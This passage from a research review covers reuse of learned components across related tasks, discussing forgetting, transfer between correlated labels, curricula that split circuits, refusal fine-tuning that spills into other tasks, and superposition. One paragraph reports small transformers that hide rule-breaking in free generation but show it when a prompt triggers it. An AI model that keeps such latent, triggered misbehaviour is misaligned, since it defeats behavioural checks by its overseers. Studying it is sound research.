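Two opposing trends explain the peak in the middle. An old unit that already points partly towards the second teacher gives the student a head start, so training pulls on it harder as $V$ rises and activates the spare unit more slowly. But the harm from moving the old unit falls as $V$ rises, because it has less far to go. Suppose the student has learned the first teacher perfectly and the old unit then turns all the way to the second. With the S-shaped function that Lee and colleagues used, the error on the first task becomes

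$$\epsilon(V) = \frac13 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{V}{2}$$

This error is 0.33 at $V = 0$, 0.17 at $V = 0.5$ and 0 at $V = 1$. As a rough illustration, we can treat $V$ as the strength of the pull towards reuse and multiply it by the error. The product is 0 at $V = 0$, 0.063 at 0.25, 0.086 at 0.5, 0.066 at 0.75 and 0 at 1.

Lee and colleagues found similar behaviour on photographs of clothing. The network first learned to separate two kinds of item, then trained on the same images blended with images of two other kinds. They measured each unit's importance to a task by how much the test error rose when they switched the unit off. They took the dot product of the two tasks' importance scores, which is high if the same units matter for both. Averaged over 200 runs, the dot product generally rose with the share of the original images in the blend, though single runs varied widely. A dot product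 also rises if every unit becomes more important, so cosine similarity would have been a cleaner measure.

### Does reuse rise steadily with relatedness?

In this setup, reuse rises steadily with relatedness if a unit counts as reused whenever it works on the new task, but not if it must also still work on the old one. At intermediate relatedness, the student uses the old unit for the second task and makes it worse at the first.

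Forgetting is therefore a poor sign of reuse. It is low both near $V = 0$, where the student leaves the old unit unchanged, and near $V = 1$, where the old unit already does the new task. Even a score that predicted forgetting perfectly could not distinguish the two cases.

Intermediate similarity remained the hardest case even when Lee and colleagues mixed examples from the first teacher into the second phase. At that similarity, a student that restarted from random weights and trained on both teachers did better on both tasks than one that had already learned from the first teacher. Pretraining on a moderately related task can therefore be worse than no pretraining.

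The peak also depends on how the student solves the first task. If no unit specialises in it, forgetting falls steadily as similarity rises, according to *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025). Specialisation depends on the student's initial weights, so two students trained on the same pairs of tasks can show different relationships between similarity and forgetting.

### Reusing a network for a correlated task

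Two tasks can also be related because their answers tend to agree. In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, a fictional Alice trains a network to name the left digit in images of two digits side by side, and a fictional Bob reuses it to name the right digit. The two digits are the same with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the right digit is random, so the correlation between the two labels is $\beta$.

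Bob freezes Alice's hidden layers and trains only the output layer. His accuracy rose with $\beta$, but some of this rise is built into the design. A network that ignored the right digit and repeated the left one would be correct with probability

$$\beta + \frac{1-\beta}{10}$$

which is 55% at $\beta = 0.5$. Bob's accuracy cannot show whether his network reads the right digit or takes this shortcut, much like the letter counters of Jain and colleagues, which counted a's and added one. An analysis of which pixels influenced the output suggests that his network relied heavily on the left side, even at $\beta = 0$. Testing it on images with independent digits would show how much it depends on the correlation.

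Even when the tasks were unrelated, Bob did better than the 10% expected from guessing. In one test at $\beta = 0$, Alice started with all the weights from Bob's half of the image set to zero. Bob reached about 49% or 69% on handwritten digits, depending on the kind of digit Alice had learned, and 19% to 20% on house numbers. Training had changed the zero weights slightly, which was enough to carry some information about his digits. Accuracy above chance is therefore not evidence that Alice's network learned anything for its own task that Bob could use.

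The study also compared accuracy before and after tuning the output layer on ordinary photographs. Alice trained a ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats, with about 94% accuracy. Bob tried the network on four other pairs:

- **Camels or cattle against beds.** The network did well on both pairs without any tuning, and better after it. Photographers may tend to take pictures of dogs, camels and cattle outdoors, and of cats and beds indoors.
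- **Coffee against coins or bread.** The network did slightly worse than chance without tuning. Tuning the output layer improved accuracy more here than on the animal pairs.

Accuracy before tuning separated related from unrelated tasks more clearly than accuracy after tuning, but it can miss a relation that runs in the opposite direction. In a simpler linear model, negatively correlated features made Bob's accuracy worse than guessing until he retrained one output weight. The study did not disable any units in Bob's networks, and freezing his hidden layers forced reuse, as in Taskonomy.

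### The same two tasks in shared or separate circuits

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026) kept two tasks fixed and varied the pretraining. Each prompt contains four strings of five symbols, each followed by a label, and then a fifth string without a label. The label is the string's first symbol in the copy-first task and its last symbol in the copy-last task. The network has to infer the rule from the four examples.

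Bruijns and colleagues pretrained two-layer transformers on one of two schedules. The balanced schedule mixed the tasks equally throughout, while the imbalanced one began with 90% copy-last prompts and moved gradually to an equal mix. All 100 networks on the imbalanced schedule learned both rules, but only 22 of the 100 on the balanced schedule did. They compared only the networks that reached at least 90% accuracy on both tasks.

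First, they replaced the output of the second layer's attention with its average. Then they ran the model on prompts whose example labels followed the wrong rule, replaced one activation with its value from the matching correct prompt, and measured how much of the lost accuracy this restored. The keys in the table are the vectors that attention heads use to decide which tokens to attend to.

| Measurement | Balanced, copy-first | Balanced, copy-last | Imbalanced, copy-first | Imbalanced, copy-last |
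|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without second-layer attention | 51.9% | 42.9% | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| Accuracy recovered through the attention keys | 99.8% | 99.3% | 81.2% | 39.0% |
| Accuracy recovered through the MLP block's input | 0.2% | 0.1% | 54.9% | 89.3% |

The balanced networks used the same attention pathway for both tasks. The imbalanced networks relied mainly on attention for copy-first and on the MLP block for copy-last, but the two circuits overlapped and the recovery figures varied a lot between networks.

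The 99.1% may overstate how separate the circuits are. An imbalanced network without its second-layer attention copied the last symbol almost every time, whichever rule the examples followed. Copying the last symbol may be the network's default, learned when that task dominated training, and the attention may correct that default on copy-first prompts.

Bruijns and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks to answer one task with a special refusal symbol. The other task made up 10% of the prompts and kept its normal answers. The balanced networks began refusing the other task too, and their accuracy on it dropped before recovering. The imbalanced networks refused it much less. This held whichever task the networks learned to refuse. Patching the fine-tuned networks suggested that refusal worked through the same components that had done the original task, so it spread to the other task when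 the two tasks shared those components.

The comparison is uneven because it includes every imbalanced network but only the minority of balanced networks that succeeded. But across many training settings, refusals of the wrong task correlated with how specialised the circuits were, and the rare balanced networks with specialised circuits fit this pattern. A constant mix of 85% and 15% also reduced the spillover, so the mixture doesn't have to change gradually, and learning one task before the other may be enough to reduce it.

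The same team found that behaviour can hide such differences. They pretrained small transformers on invented personal profiles, some of which broke rules such as "anyone named Alice is a builder", and then fine-tuned them only on profiles that followed the rules. Balanced networks were pretrained on a constant share of rule-breaking profiles, while imbalanced ones got few at first and many later. After fine-tuning, both kinds almost never broke a rule when generating text freely, but the balanced networks were more likely to break a specific rule when a prompt triggered it.

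### Relatedness belongs to a task and a model together

Any score calculated only from the copy-first and copy-last prompts is the same for both groups of networks, so it could not predict that refusal would spill over in only one group. Relatedness, in the sense that matters for reuse, depends on the network that has learned the tasks. A score that uses the network's activations can distinguish the two groups. Before refusal training, the cosine similarity between final-layer activations on the two tasks was close to 1 in the balanced networks and close to 0 in the imbalanced ones.

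The scale of the pretrained weights also affects reuse. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) describes small networks fine-tuned on a task that required a single pretrained feature. At their original scale, the networks learned a solution that used essentially one feature. When the researchers multiplied the pretrained weights by 10 before fine-tuning on the same task, this selective reuse disappeared.

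Models don't always learn separate circuits for two very different rules. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes small models trained on prompts where a cue indicated whether to copy a symbol from the prompt or apply a memorised substitution. Six of the seven models that learned both rules used separable components, and one did not.

### Overlap and strength

A mechanism's strength can also determine whether it survives later training. Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, built artificial data from known features. The network had to compress up to 50 features into a few numbers (nine or five in two settings), so the features' directions overlapped. It learned several tasks in sequence while revisiting some old examples.

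If $w_i$ is the network's activation vector for feature $i$ alone, the feature's strength and overlap are

$$R_i = \lVert w_i \rVert, \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{w_j \cdot w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert}\right)^2$$

Forgetting here means that $R_i$ shrinks during training. Wasilewski and colleagues fitted an equation for the rate of change of $R_i$ and found that weak, heavily overlapped features lost the most. Strong features resisted loss even when they overlapped with many others, so overlap alone did not determine forgetting.

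However, $R$ and $S$ are not independent. Suppose two features have the vectors $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. The strong feature has $R = 3$ and $S = 1$, while the weak one has $R \approx 1.4$ and $S = 4.5$. The weak feature gets a higher overlap score because its neighbour is strong. The exact terms of the fitted equation also varied between runs, although the direction of the main effects was reportedly stable.

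The tasks here used separate sets of features, so the experiment couldn't test whether a network reuses a feature from an earlier task. Wasilewski and colleagues also measured the strength of the representations, not whether the network's answers got worse. Still, their result suggests that circuit overlap may have predicted damage in only two of the four language models that Li, Sen and colleagues fine-tuned partly because the overlap score counted strong and weak connections equally.

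### From small networks to language models

A counterexample in a small network can refute a claim about all networks, such as the claim that the data alone determine reuse. It does not show how often that claim fails in large language models, and several features of the small experiments make it hard to apply their numbers to those models.

The student in the teacher–student setup had a spare unit and separate output weights for each task. A language model uses the same output layer for every task, and it may have few idle components after pretraining on a huge variety of text. It is also unclear which part of a language model corresponds to one of the student's hidden units. Lee and colleagues suggest that other networks may either reuse or activate clusters of units. The contrast that Li and Subramani found between heads and neurons suggests that whether a researcher finds reuse would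 depend on which kind of component they measure.

Some results from language models are consistent with the small experiments. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that similar tasks share many of the attention heads that represent them, while unrelated tasks often use different ones. The same head can also produce different outputs for different tasks. The pretraining experiments by Feng and colleagues, in which early exposure to music data reduced later forgetting, more closely resemble the curriculum study.

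Bruijns and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their effect occurs in larger models, which learn many tasks at once. Researchers could test this by adding two artificial tasks to the pretraining text of a small language model, training one version on the tasks mixed together and another on one task after the other. They could then fine-tune both versions to refuse one task, count how often each version refuses the other, and use patching to check whether the two tasks shared components before fine-tuning.
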